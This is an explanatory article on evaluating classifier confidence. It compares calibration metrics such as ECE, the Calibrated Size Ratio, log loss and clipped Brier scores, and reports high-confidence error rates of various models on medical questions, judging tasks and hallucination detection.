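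Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. ECE is usually computed with fifteen bins of equal width, so the top bin runs from about 0.933 to 1. Suppose a classifier makes 500 predictions at 0.95 and 500 at 0.99, with 15 errors in each group. All of them fall in the top bin, where accuracy is 97% and mean confidence is 0.97, so the ECE is 0, although the error rate at 0.99 is three times what it should be. Li and Hoiem instead use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. These would separate the two groups and give an ECE of at least 0.02, but the ECE still wouldn't show which group is overconfident.

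A single additional error can have little effect on the expected calibration error (ECE). Martin-Maroto and colleagues rewrite the ECE formula to show that each of N predictions contributes at most 1/N. In a test of 1,000 predictions, an error made with 0.9999 confidence therefore adds at most about 0.001. They also prove that, for any test set with at least one error, confidences can be chosen so that the ECE stays below 1/N while their own measure of risk is arbitrarily large.

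### The Calibrated Size Ratio

That measure is the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which weights each error by how improbable the classifier declared it to be:

CSR = (1/N) × sum over wrong predictions of 1 / (1 − confidence)

A calibrated prediction at confidence c has probability 1 − c of being wrong, and an error adds 1/(1 − c) to the sum. Its expected contribution is 1 at any confidence, so the expected CSR is also 1. A CSR above 1 suggests overconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret a CSR of 10 to mean that one would expect the observed errors from a calibrated dataset ten times as large.

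In a test of 1,000 predictions, a single error at 0.9999 adds 10,000/1,000, or 10, to the CSR. In the invented test, using each row's mean confidence, the eight confident errors add 8/0.004 = 2,000 to the sum and the other 92 add about 649. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives a CSR of 2.65. Dividing the errors found by the errors expected, as Bennette and colleagues do, gives 100/92.6, or 1.08, because all errors count equally in this ratio and most of them are at low confidence. For the top row alone, both measures give 5.

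#### What the weight means

The weight has a simple meaning in terms of costs. At confidence c, the largest cost ratio at which one would still act is c/(1 − c), and

1/(1 − c) = 1 + c/(1 − c)

The weight equals one plus the largest cost ratio that the prediction's confidence would justify, so at 0.99 it is 1 + 99 = 100. If the company acts on every prediction, gaining 1 when it is right and losing that cost ratio when it is wrong, its average profit is 1 − CSR, because each error brings a loss and also forfeits the gain of 1. With a CSR of 2.65, the company loses an average of 1.65 per prediction on bets that should have broken even.

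Real decisions rarely have such costs. If the cost ratio is 9 for every message, an error at 0.9999 confidence costs the company 9, the same as an error at 0.95, but it has 500 times the weight in the CSR. The CSR tests whether the confidences can be trusted, but it can't replace calculating the loss at the actual cost ratio. It also doesn't measure whether the confidences are useful. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 has a CSR of 1 and an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to review. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the CSR with a confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the share of total confidence that falls on correct predictions. For the invented test it is 91.5%, compared with a plain accuracy of 90%.

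#### Chance variation

A rare error with a large weight makes the CSR unstable. For a calibrated classifier, its standard deviation is approximately

σ = (1/N) × √(sum over all predictions of confidence / (1 − confidence))

The z-score, (CSR − 1)/σ, is the number of standard deviations by which the CSR exceeds its expected value of 1. The risk probability P_risk is the share of a normal distribution below this z-score. In the invented test, σ is 0.33 and z is about 5.1, so P_risk is above 0.999999.

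P_risk is the approximate probability that a calibrated classifier would have produced a lower CSR, which makes it one minus a p-value. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe it as the probability that a set of confidences is risky, but it doesn't give the probability that the classifier being tested is overconfident.

The approximation is also poor when errors are rare. A perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 1,000 predictions, all at 0.9999, will make at least one error in 9.5% of such tests. Yet a single error gives a CSR of 10, a σ of 3.16 and a P_risk of 0.998, which looks like strong evidence of overconfidence. The invented test has a milder version of this problem. Eight or more errors in 400 predictions at 0.996 would happen by chance about once in 4,000 tests, whereas the z-score implies odds of millions to one. The classifier in that test still appears overconfident, but when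 a high P_risk rests on only one or two errors, it is better to calculate the exact probability.

Simulations support the measure for less extreme data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues drew confidences from ten distributions and generated right and wrong answers for various degrees of calibration. Depending on the distribution, the average P_risk was between 0.09 and 0.42 for calibrated classifiers and between 0.87 and 1 for overconfident ones. With a threshold of three standard deviations, false alarms occurred in 0.7% of samples of 100 predictions and 0.3% of the largest samples, compared with the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution. In one distribution with many confidences very close to 1, the CSR of calibrated classifiers averaged 0.80 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of about 10. Most samples contained none of the rare errors that would have raised the average, so a reassuring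 CSR is weak evidence that such a classifier is calibrated.

The researchers say they have not thoroughly analysed numerical stability for confidences near 1 or studied the normal approximation in detail for small samples. They also do not know whether CSR and the confidence-weighted measures are enough to evaluate a classifier's confidences fully, or whether these measures could guide recalibration. They note that a good result applies only to data like the test data, so P_risk may mislead after a distribution shift.

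The formula fails at a confidence of exactly 1, where a single error makes the CSR infinite. This matters for models that round their probabilities. In the Portuguese test described earlier, Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00 and got four wrong. If 1.00 stands for 0.995, the CSR of these answers is 1.10, but if it stands for 0.999, the CSR is 5.5. Replacing 1 with a slightly lower number avoids dividing by zero, but the CSR then depends heavily on the number chosen.

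### Log loss and the Brier score

ECE and CSR measure only how well confidence matches accuracy. Two older measures, the Brier score and log loss, also reward a classifier for telling cases apart. Let q be the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. With two classes, the Brier score is the average of (1 − q)² and log loss is the average of −ln q, where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better for both. A single error in a choice between two classes adds the following before averaging:

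| Confidence of the wrong prediction | Brier score | Log loss | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 10,000 |

The Brier penalty is almost at its maximum of 1 for an error made with 0.99 confidence. Log loss has no upper limit and grows by 2.30 each time the stated chance of error falls by a factor of ten. With two classes, the log loss of an error is the logarithm of its weight in the CSR. Li and Hoiem regard the unlimited penalty as the main drawback of log loss, and restrict probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before calculating it. No error can then add more than 6.91, but errors at 0.999 and 0.9999 receive the same loss.

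#### Averages over cost ratios

Each of these penalties corresponds to an assumption about costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains the connection, which goes back to work from the 1960s. Suppose people with different costs use a classifier that gives the probability of an event. Each person has two costs, scaled to add up to 1: t for acting when the event does not happen, and 1 − t for holding back when it does. The person should act when the probability exceeds t.

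Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that does not happen. Everyone whose threshold t is below 0.99 acts and loses t, and everyone else does not act and loses nothing. If all values of t from 0 to 1 are equally common, the average loss is 0.99²/2, or 0.490. The Brier penalty is 0.99², or 0.980. The Brier score is thus twice the average loss when thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 that their losses require, but this does not affect rankings because the factor is the same for every classifier.

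The Brier score spreads people evenly over decision thresholds, so only 1% of them have a threshold above 0.99, where a wrong action costs more than 99 times as much as a missed one. The score is therefore not very sensitive to what happens in that range. Log loss averages the same losses but weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which spreads people evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. Every tenfold range of cost ratios then counts equally, so 100 to 1,000 counts as much as 10 to 100. A wrong prediction at 0.9999 misleads everyone with a cost ratio up to 9,999. As confidence approaches 1, the error misleads people with ever higher cost ratios, and log loss grows without limit.

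Even log loss can hide confident errors among many ordinary ones. If the invented test had only two classes, its log loss would be 0.273 and its Brier score 0.077. The eight confident errors would account for 16% of the log loss and 10% of the Brier score, compared with 76% of the CSR. Both scores are useful for comparing classifiers across many possible uses, but neither average shows whether confident predictions are safe to act on.

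### When the range of costs is known

Few companies face every cost ratio from zero to infinity. Critics of the Brier score had objected that it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use, and Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over thresholds between two limits, a and b. The calculation of this clipped Brier score takes four steps:

1. Replace every probability below a with a, and every probability above b with b.
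2. Calculate the Brier score of the result.
3. Subtract the score that a perfect classifier would get after the same replacement.
4. Divide by b − a.

Take the bank whose cost ratio lies somewhere between 50 and 200, so that its threshold for releasing a payment is between 0.980 and 0.995. A fraudulent payment that the classifier calls legitimate with a probability of 0.999 gets a penalty of (0.995² − 0.980²)/0.015, or 1.975. A legitimate payment with a probability of 0.97, which the bank would keep frozen, gets (0.020² − 0.005²)/0.015, or 0.025. The release of a fraud thus counts 79 times as much as a lost fee. (This is less than 125, the midpoint between 50 and 200, because the method spreads its weight evenly over thresholds, and even steps in the threshold are smaller steps in the cost ratio at the lower end.)

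A fraud given a 0.9999 probability of being legitimate would get the same score, 1.975, as one given 0.999. That is right for this bank because it would have released both payments at any cost ratio in its range. But if its losses per fraud later rise enough to push the cost ratio outside that range, the bank has to recalculate the score.

The choice of threshold range can reverse the ranking of models. Flores and colleagues tested four models that predict breast cancer risk, which doctors use when deciding whether to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines recommend different risk thresholds, from 1.66% to 3%, so a doctor who withholds the drug is relying on a probability of at least 97% that the patient will not develop cancer. Three of the models had the same ordinary Brier score of 0.0263. The fourth, which the researchers had adapted to a threshold of 2%, did much worse at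 0.0415. But when the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the adapted model's score was about 18% better than those of the other three.

Calibration, too, may matter only near the threshold, as Flores, Smith and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). If a classifier's confidence in each case falls on the same side of the threshold as a calibrated confidence would, its decisions are as good as if it were calibrated everywhere. At a cost ratio of 99, a confidence of 0.9999 that should have been 0.996 does no harm, because both are above the threshold of 0.99.

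Most published evaluations are much cruder. Flores and colleagues had a language model examine 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of them, more than half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Using accuracy to evaluate software that must choose between two actions assumes that both mistakes cost the same. The clipped score assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the event occurs, and that the event is as common in use as in the test. Flores and colleagues have not yet extended it to more than two classes.

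### The value of a classifier that may abstain

None of these scores includes the option of passing a case to a person. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, propose a measure that does. With the gains and losses of the break-even rule, where u is the cost ratio, the average value per case is

value = coverage × (1 − (1 + u) × accepted error rate)

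This is a rearranged form of their formula. A value of zero means the classifier is no better than handing every case to a person, and a negative value means it does harm. In the invented test, accepting predictions at 0.90 or above covers 70% of cases, with 26 errors in 700, which gives a value of 0.44 at a cost ratio of 9. At a cost ratio of 99, the same classifier does harm even if only predictions at 0.99 or above are accepted, because the value is 0.40 × (1 − 100 × 0.02), or −0.40.

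Sayin and colleagues compared models on several text tasks, accepting a prediction when its confidence exceeded the break-even level. One task was to judge whether Amazon reviews of kitchen products were favourable. At a cost ratio of 10, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Value at a cost ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SieBERT, a language model adapted to judging sentiment | 0.865 | −0.454 |
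| GPT-3, trained further on reviews | 0.853 | 0.251 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.782 | 0.034 |

SieBERT was the most accurate model, but its value was negative, meaning that using it was worse than using no model, because too many of its errors passed the threshold. It was also more accurate than GPT-3 on reviews of books, DVDs and electronics, but its value was negative there too, while GPT-3's was slightly positive. All these models are old, and the highest cost ratio in the study was 10, but even at that ratio, choosing the most accurate model would have been worse than using none.

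With two classes, accuracy ranks models exactly as value does when an error costs as much as a correct answer gains. Confidence is never below 0.5, so at this cost ratio of 1 the break-even rule accepts every prediction, and the value is 2 × accuracy − 1. Sayin and colleagues' claim that anyone who compares models by accuracy is assuming that errors cost nothing is therefore a little too strong. Accuracy becomes misleading when errors cost more than correct answers gain, which they report was true of every business case they had met.

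### A cost for each example

When someone can look up the loss in each case, as with the amount of a payment, an evaluation can simply add up the actual losses. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, address cases where no such figure exists. Their measure, normalized excess cost, is

(sum of the costs of the misclassified examples) / (sum of the costs of all examples)

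If all examples cost the same, this is the ordinary error rate. If they don't, Kang and Mussmann suggest three sources for the costs. When several people have labelled an example, the cost can be the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)). A comment that all ten annotators call toxic then has a cost of 2.40, and one on which they split six to four has a cost of 0.34. When a label comes from a measurement, such as blood pressure above 130, the cost can be the distance from the cut-off. If there is only one annotator, the cost can be that person's rating of how clear the case is.

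On 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier for toxic language had an error rate of 5.34% but a normalized excess cost of only 1.76%. Most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about. The relative difference between the two measures was smaller on other tasks. They were 6.7% and 4.2% for detecting injuries in photographs of turkeys, 21.7% and 14.8% for high blood pressure, and 11.7% and 10.4% for telling wild plants from cultivated ones. The result also depends on how votes are converted into costs. Another reasonable formula gave 0.86% for the comments, about half the original figure. Normalized excess cost ranked the methods in the study almost exactly as the error rate did, so it is more useful for judging how serious the errors are than for choosing a classifier.

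The measure is useful only if clear cases matter more. That may be true of comment moderation, where either decision is defensible when annotators split six to four, but it is false for the bank, because a fraud that looks legitimate to half of the investigators costs as much as an obvious one. Weighting by agreement would give less weight to the frauds that are hardest to catch. Kang and Mussmann accept that known costs should take precedence, and warn that disagreement can also reflect bias if the annotators include few members of an affected group. Their measure uses the predicted class and ignores the confidence, so it has to be calculated for the accepted predictions alone to show anything about high-confidence errors. When they did so, it generally fell as they accepted fewer and more confident predictions.

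### How many labels a claim needs

Every one of these measures comes from a finite sample, and rare errors require a large one. Suppose someone checks n randomly chosen accepted predictions and finds no errors. If the true accuracy were only 99%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 accepted cases without an error support the claim that accuracy is at least 99%, at a confidence level of 95%. (The 95% describes the reliability of the test procedure and has nothing to do with the classifier's confidence.) The numbers for stricter claims follow in the same way:

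| Claimed accuracy | Accepted cases needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, ruling out an error rate of p or higher takes about 3/p correct cases in a row. Showing that acting at least breaks even at a cost ratio of u takes about 3 × (1 + u), which is 300 for a cost ratio of 99 and 3,000 for 999.

Errors in the sample raise the number of cases needed. A claim of 99% requires 473 cases if the sample contains one error, and 628 if it contains two. The tester should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the results look good will eventually support a false claim.

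Many good classifiers would also fail a test that uses the minimum sample. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99.5% makes half as many errors as the maximum for a 99% claim, but it has only a 22% chance of classifying all 299 cases correctly. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 74%. A company that expects its classifier to be only slightly more accurate than necessary should plan for a much larger sample and allow for some errors in it.

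All these numbers refer to accepted cases. If only 40% of messages pass the acceptance threshold, finding 299 accepted ones takes about 750 messages, although people need to label only the 299. Making a separate claim for each language or customer group requires 299 accepted messages from each. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. Three hundred messages that follow the same template may provide little more evidence than one.

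### Wrong test labels

All of this assumes that the test labels are correct. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be wrong in 1% of cases. In a two-class test, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% will appear to have an error rate of about 1.1%, if its errors are unrelated to the labelling mistakes. About ten of every eleven apparent errors will then be due to wrong labels. The rate of wrong labels thus sets a floor on the apparent error rate, which a larger sample doesn't lower. For a perfect classifier to have an even chance of showing no errors in 2,995 cases, no more than about one label in 4,300 can be wrong.

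Wrong labels distort the measured rate of high-confidence errors most, because genuine high-confidence errors are rare. In the invented test, eight of the 400 predictions at 0.99 or above disagreed with their labels. If 1% of labels were wrong, about four of those eight disagreements would be labelling mistakes, and the true E99 would be close to 1% instead of 2%. The effect on CSR is worse, since one wrong label on a prediction at 0.9999 adds 10 to the result of a 1,000-case test.

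Test labels from a language model can be far too unreliable for measuring a low error rate. Kang and Mussmann found that a language model's labels matched those of human annotators on 72.6% of 500 online comments and 68.0% of 300 turkey photographs. Some of these cases are ambiguous, and the human labels are not always right either. But with disagreement on more than a quarter of cases, neither set of labels could be used to check whether a classifier is right 99% of the time.

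Labelling mistakes can also hide real errors. A clerk who sees "billing, 0.99" before choosing a label may accept that answer even when it is wrong. If a model produces the test labels, it may have learned the same mistakes as the classifier. When the label and the prediction give the same wrong answer, the error isn't counted, so the measured error rate can be lower than the true one.

An expert can recheck the eight confident disagreements with little effort. But rechecking only those can lower the measured error rate and never raise it, because each corrected label removes an apparent error. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the 392 confident predictions that matched their labels, without seeing either the label or the prediction.

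## How often real classifiers make high-confidence errors

Early evidence comes from Li and Hoiem, who introduced E99 and tested image classifiers on photographs from inside and outside the group used for training. One classifier, trained to recognize gender, was 12 times as likely to be wrong at 99% confidence when the person's age group was missing from its training data. This increase alone doesn't prove that the classifier was overconfident. If E99 rose from 0.05% to 0.6%, it would still be below the 1% limit implied by that confidence, but if it rose from 0.5% to 6%, it would be far above the limit.

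Researchers have counted high-confidence errors on medical questions, bank records, chatbot answers and much else. Some classifiers made no more errors than their confidence levels implied, and others made several times as many.

### One program on 15 datasets

Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) to XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a classifier out of many small decision trees. They trained it on 15 public datasets. Most were tables of records on subjects such as bank customers, breast tumours and phishing websites, and two were collections of small images. For each dataset, they calculated the CSR on separate test cases three times: with XGBoost's raw probabilities, with probabilities recalibrated by isotonic regression, which fits a stepped curve, and with probabilities recalibrated by Platt scaling, which fits a smooth one.

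A calibrated classifier has an expected CSR of 1. The table shows the number of datasets, out of 15, on which the CSR exceeded 1 by more than one or three standard deviations, and the number expected by chance alone.

| Probabilities | More than 1 standard deviation above | More than 3 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6 | 2 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 | 10 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 | 0 |
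| Expected by chance under calibration | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.02 to 0.1 |

Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe every dataset in the first column of counts as having a risky confidence profile, but some would fall in that column by chance. A normal distribution puts 15.87% of results more than one standard deviation above the mean, which is 2.4 datasets out of 15. In their simulations of calibrated classifiers, the share was 9.8%, or 1.5 datasets. Chance alone would produce six or more in about 2% of experiments at the first rate and 0.2% at the second. The raw probabilities are therefore probably too high on some of the six datasets, but the count doesn't show which.

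The three datasets after Platt scaling are not evidence of overconfidence. Three or more such datasets would appear by chance in 43% of experiments using the first share and 18% using the second. The wine quality dataset hardly belongs in the count, because its results are identical in all three versions. Its rarest classes had too few examples for normal recalibration.

With raw probabilities, two CSRs were more than three standard deviations above 1, which is much harder to explain by chance. The CSR was 1.35 for predicting credit-card defaults (8.3 standard deviations above 1) and 1.19 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles (5.2). Both excesses were moderate. The highest raw CSR, 3.36 on data from phones' motion sensors, was only 2.7 standard deviations above 1. Since the CSR adds up errors at every confidence, these figures don't show how many of the excess errors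 were made with confidence above 0.90 or 0.99.

### Errors at claimed certainty

After isotonic regression, the average CSR over the 15 datasets was about 326,000. It was this large because of how the researchers capped confidence. Isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly 1 to a range of scores if all the recalibration cases in that range belong to one class. An error at 1 makes the CSR infinite, so they capped every confidence at 1 − 10⁻⁸. In a test of N cases, one error at that cap adds 10⁸/N to the CSR, compared with 10⁴/N at a cap of 0.9999.

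The cap makes it possible to work back from the published figures to the number of errors. The breast cancer test had 114 cases, so each error at the cap added 877,193 to the CSR. The reported CSR of 2,631,579 therefore corresponds to three such errors. The standard deviation, 924.18, likewise reveals how many predictions were at the cap:

(924.18 × 114)² / 10⁸ = 111

So the classifier claimed certainty for 111 of its 114 predictions and got three of them wrong. Those were its only errors in the test, which means that reviewing the three less certain predictions would have caught nothing. The same arithmetic gives these counts for other datasets:

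| Dataset | Predictions at claimed certainty | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 17 | 1 | 5.9% |
| Breast cancer | 111 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Phishing websites | 1,777 | 4 | 0.23% |
| Higgs boson (particle physics) | 983 | 1 | 0.10% |
| Forest cover type | about 14,460 | 3 | 0.02% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5,066 | 0 | 0% |

The ten datasets that exceeded three standard deviations had one to five such errors each. Together they had 24 among roughly 26,000 predictions, or about one in 1,100.

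Predictions made with 100% confidence should produce no errors, so all 24 are excess errors. How much they matter depends on the cost ratio. Acting on the forest predictions would have been worthwhile at any cost ratio up to about 4,800, but acting on the breast cancer predictions would have been worthwhile only up to 36. These limits are rough because each is based on only three errors. With 3 errors in 111 breast cancer predictions, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 7.7%.

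On the forest data, isotonic regression also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.022 to 0.002. The ECE alone would not have revealed the three errors made with 100% confidence.

### Medical examination questions

In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) counted the confident errors of 13 typed decision models on the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a public collection of four-option questions in the style of American medical licensing examinations. The table shows the results for cases where a model gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 or more.

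| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers at 0.90 or above | Wrong | Error rate | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 88.3% | 877 | 15 | 1.71% | 10% |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4% | 867 | 16 | 1.85% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 979 | 26 | 2.66% | 19% |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 963 | 29 | 3.01% | 19% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 199 | 6 | 3.02% | 1% |
| Clef | 84.8% | 832 | 28 | 3.37% | 14% |
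| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 79.6% | 698 | 36 | 5.16% | 14% |
| Clef Omni | 79.4% | 504 | 27 | 5.36% | 10% |
| Mercury Decide | 85.2% | 1,042 | 77 | 7.39% | 41% |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 486 | 47 | 9.67% | 14% |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 1,017 | 110 | 10.82% | 50% |
| Drex v1.5 | 73.5% | 697 | 80 | 11.48% | 24% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 752 | 96 | 12.77% | 28% |

An error rate below 10% doesn't prove that a model was calibrated, and neither does an E99 below 1%. The error rate expected of a calibrated model depends on the mean probability in the group, and it is as high as 10% only if every answer was at exactly 0.90. If that mean is unknown, only an error rate above 10% establishes overconfidence.

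Three models had error rates above 10%, but sampling error could explain the excess for two of them. The 95% intervals for Solar Decide (9.1% to 12.9%) and Drex both include 10%. Only Solar Decide Flash, with an interval of about 10.6% to 15.3%, was clearly overconfident on these counts alone.

Jev's 877 answers had a mean probability of 0.982. A well-calibrated model would be expected to make about 16 errors on them, and Jev made 15. Solar Decide's 1,017 answers had a mean probability of 0.979, so a user who saw only the probabilities would have trusted it about as much as Jev. But Solar Decide made 110 errors, when a well-calibrated model would be expected to make about 21.

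The other models' errors would be consistent with calibrated probabilities if the mean probability were low enough. Mercury Decide would need a mean of 0.926. Clef Flash would need 0.903, which is possible only if almost all its 486 answers had probabilities just above 0.90. Both models are probably overconfident, but the error counts don't prove it.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to confident errors. Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 classifiers, yet its error rate at confidence of 0.90 or above was less than half that of Mercury Decide, which answered 85% of all questions correctly. Kev 4B's rate was low because it reported confidence that high on only 16% of the questions. At a cost ratio of 9, where the break-even confidence is 0.90, the value measure from the previous section is 0.57 per question for both Jev and GPT-6 Luna, but only 0.11 for Kev 4B. Solar Decide scored −0.07,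 so acting on its confident answers would have been slightly worse than ignoring them.

Exam questions are easier to score than clinical decisions, but they have weaknesses as a test. MedQA is public, so its questions may have been in the models' training data, and the models might do worse on new ones. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that may refer to missing images, though excluding them changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

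### Judging other models' answers

Companies also use models to judge the answers that other models write. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared Jev with 16 other judges on this work, including GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model from OpenAI. In two of the tests, the judge chose the better of two responses. RewardBench contains ordinary preferences, while JudgeBench has harder questions on which one response is objectively correct. In the third test, HaluEval, the judge decided whether supplied evidence supported an answer. The errors at a confidence of 0.90 or above were:

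| Test | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 24 of 1,155 (2.1%) | 3.5% |
| JudgeBench | 9 of 138 (6.5%) | 2.0% |
| HaluEval | 171 of 2,491 (6.9%) | 296 of 2,883 (10.3%) |

On RewardBench, 21% of Jev's errors were at this level, compared with 12% on JudgeBench. The shares were 41% and 25% for GPT-6 Astra, and 53% and 68% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sending every judgment below 0.90 confidence to review would therefore catch most of Jev's errors on both tests, but fewer than a third of Gemini's on JudgeBench. However, Jev's confident judgments on JudgeBench were wrong three times as often as GPT-6 Astra's, because Jev makes many more errors there in total.

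None of Jev's three rates is above 10%, so none proves overconfidence. A stricter check uses only the judgments Jev gave a confidence of 1. There were 2,332 across the three tests, and 97.8% agreed with the label, which leaves about 51 apparent errors. Jev rounds confidence to two decimals, so 1 can mean 0.995, but even if every judgment had a confidence of 0.995, we would expect only about 12 errors.

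Most of the 51 may be wrong labels, though. GPT-6 Astra and Jev either both matched the label or both contradicted it on all but 2 of the 2,332 items. A member of the research team then checked disputed items without seeing the labels or the models' answers. Of 26 HaluEval items on which both models had apparently erred, 24 had labels that the evidence did not support. If this share held for the 51, only about 4 would be real errors, well within what calibration allows. That estimate extrapolates from a small sample of one test, but it shows how much the result can depend on the labels.

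The same check affects the figure of 171 errors. The sample included 240 HaluEval answers. Jev appeared to get 30 of them wrong and GPT-6 Astra 32, but after correction only 10 of Jev's errors and 4 of GPT-6 Astra's remained. These counts include errors at every confidence level, so they don't give a corrected rate for 0.90 and above. They do show that Jev's 6.9% is much too high, and that GPT-6 Astra's 10.3% isn't proof of overconfidence, although it is over the 10% line.

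In a smaller test, three models made far more errors than their confidence implied, and wrong labels can hardly explain the excess. Li and colleagues had the models judge 200 general responses for invented content without giving them any reference text. Jev's mean confidence was 0.91, which implies 18 errors, but it made 93. GPT-4.1 mini made 92 errors where its confidence implied 12, and GPT-5.4 made 88 where its confidence implied 8. All three did little better than chance. For Jev's confidence to match its accuracy, more than a third of the labels would have to be wrong. Its confidence was also no higher on its correct judgments than on its errors, so raising the acceptance threshold would not have helped.

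Jev was also more often confidently wrong when the worse of two responses was more elaborately written. On RM-Bench, another set of paired responses, its error rate at probabilities of 0.90 or above was 7.9% when the worse response was more elaborate and 1.5% when the better one was. Both figures are based on Jev's average probability across the two orders in which it could see the responses.

### Detecting hallucinations

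In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested how well models detect hallucinations in 9,852 items from six datasets. They used a broad definition with five types of hallucination: contradictions of known facts, fabricated facts, conflicts with a source text, contradictions within a response, and violations of the user's instructions. For each item, the model had to indicate whether the response contained one particular type and give a probability. The team compared five decision models, including Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model that wrote out its own probability estimate.

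GPT-6 Luna gave 65% of its decisions a confidence of 0.90 or more, and 23% of these were wrong, averaged over the five types. A calibrated classifier would get at most 10% of such decisions wrong, so GPT-6 Luna was overconfident. These decisions contained 47% of its errors, which would have remained if only decisions below 0.90 had been sent to a person.

GPT-6 Sol was more extreme, giving a confidence of 0.90 or more to 88% of its decisions, which included 69% of its errors. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.16, and since mean confidence can't be above 1, its overall error rate was at least 16%. So at least 0.69 × 0.16 / 0.88, or about 12.5%, of its high-confidence decisions were wrong. This lower limit is rough because the calculation combines averages that the researchers took in slightly different ways, but it suggests that GPT-6 Sol was overconfident at this level too.

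The other four decision models made between 10% and 30% of their errors with a confidence of 0.90 or above. These shares alone are a poor measure of overconfidence because they also depend on how often a model is highly confident. Clef had the lowest share, at 10%, but only 25% of its decisions had such high confidence. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy over all decisions is a better measure. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by between 0.04 and 0.12 for the four models, so they were mildly overconfident on average. Liu and colleagues found that the models' confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones only moderately well, and least well for violated instructions.

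### Dataset against model

A classifier's good record on one task may not carry over to the next. Liu and colleagues calculated the gap between confidence and accuracy for each decision model on each dataset, and found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in those gaps and the model for 15%. The rest came from particular combinations of model and dataset. For example, on conflicts with a source text, GPT-6 Luna's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.31, and the model was right less than half the time at every level of confidence from 0.55 to 0.95.

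Comparisons between studies also suggest that the rate of high-confidence errors depends on the task and the data. GPT-6 Luna was wrong on 2.7% of its confident medical answers and on 23% of its confident decisions about hallucinations. A hospital that knew only the first figure could not have predicted the second. Researchers tuned XGBoost the same way throughout, yet its raw CSR ranged from 0.21 on one dataset to 3.36 on another. Chance accounts for some of that range.

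But the model matters too, as the medical benchmark shows. All 13 models answered the same questions, and their error rates at 0.90 or above ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. Duan and colleagues found an even wider spread when they compared 25 configurations of decision models and general language models on 10,938 questions from ten fields, including medicine, law, finance and mathematics. The questions came from 36 datasets. Some of the results were:

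| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SII-Decision-27B | 79.2% | 0.015 |
| Intern-Decision-4B | 70.7% | 0.015 |
| Kev-27B | 77.2% | 0.036 |
| Jev | 78.4% | 0.053 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, reasoning before it answers | 80.4% | 0.078 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 79.9% | 0.131 |
| Laya | 26.3% | 0.249 |

Duan and colleagues built SII-Decision-27B themselves. The general language models were as accurate as the best decision models, but all of them had a higher ECE than Jev. Intern-Decision-4B was wrong much more often than GPT-6 Sol, but its probabilities were far closer to its actual accuracy than GPT-6 Sol's were. A model with an ECE of 0.015 can still make far more errors at probabilities above 0.99 than those probabilities imply, and the overall figures don't show how many errors each model made in that range.

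The two sets of results are compatible because the share of variance a factor explains depends on which models and tasks the researchers compare. Liu and colleagues chose five fairly strong decision models and tasks of very different difficulty, so most of the variation came from the tasks. If they had included a model as weak as Laya, the choice of model would probably have explained a larger share. Some of the 58% may also reflect labeling errors rather than task difficulty, since a dataset with many wrong labels makes every model look overconfident.

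A poor result in a published comparison can be enough to rule out a model, but a good result doesn't show that the model will be reliable on new data. Solar Decide's 110 errors are a good reason to distrust its confidence on medical questions. Jev's 15 errors are consistent with good calibration on MedQA, but when Jev had to judge prose without a reference text, it did no better than chance, with a mean confidence of 0.91.

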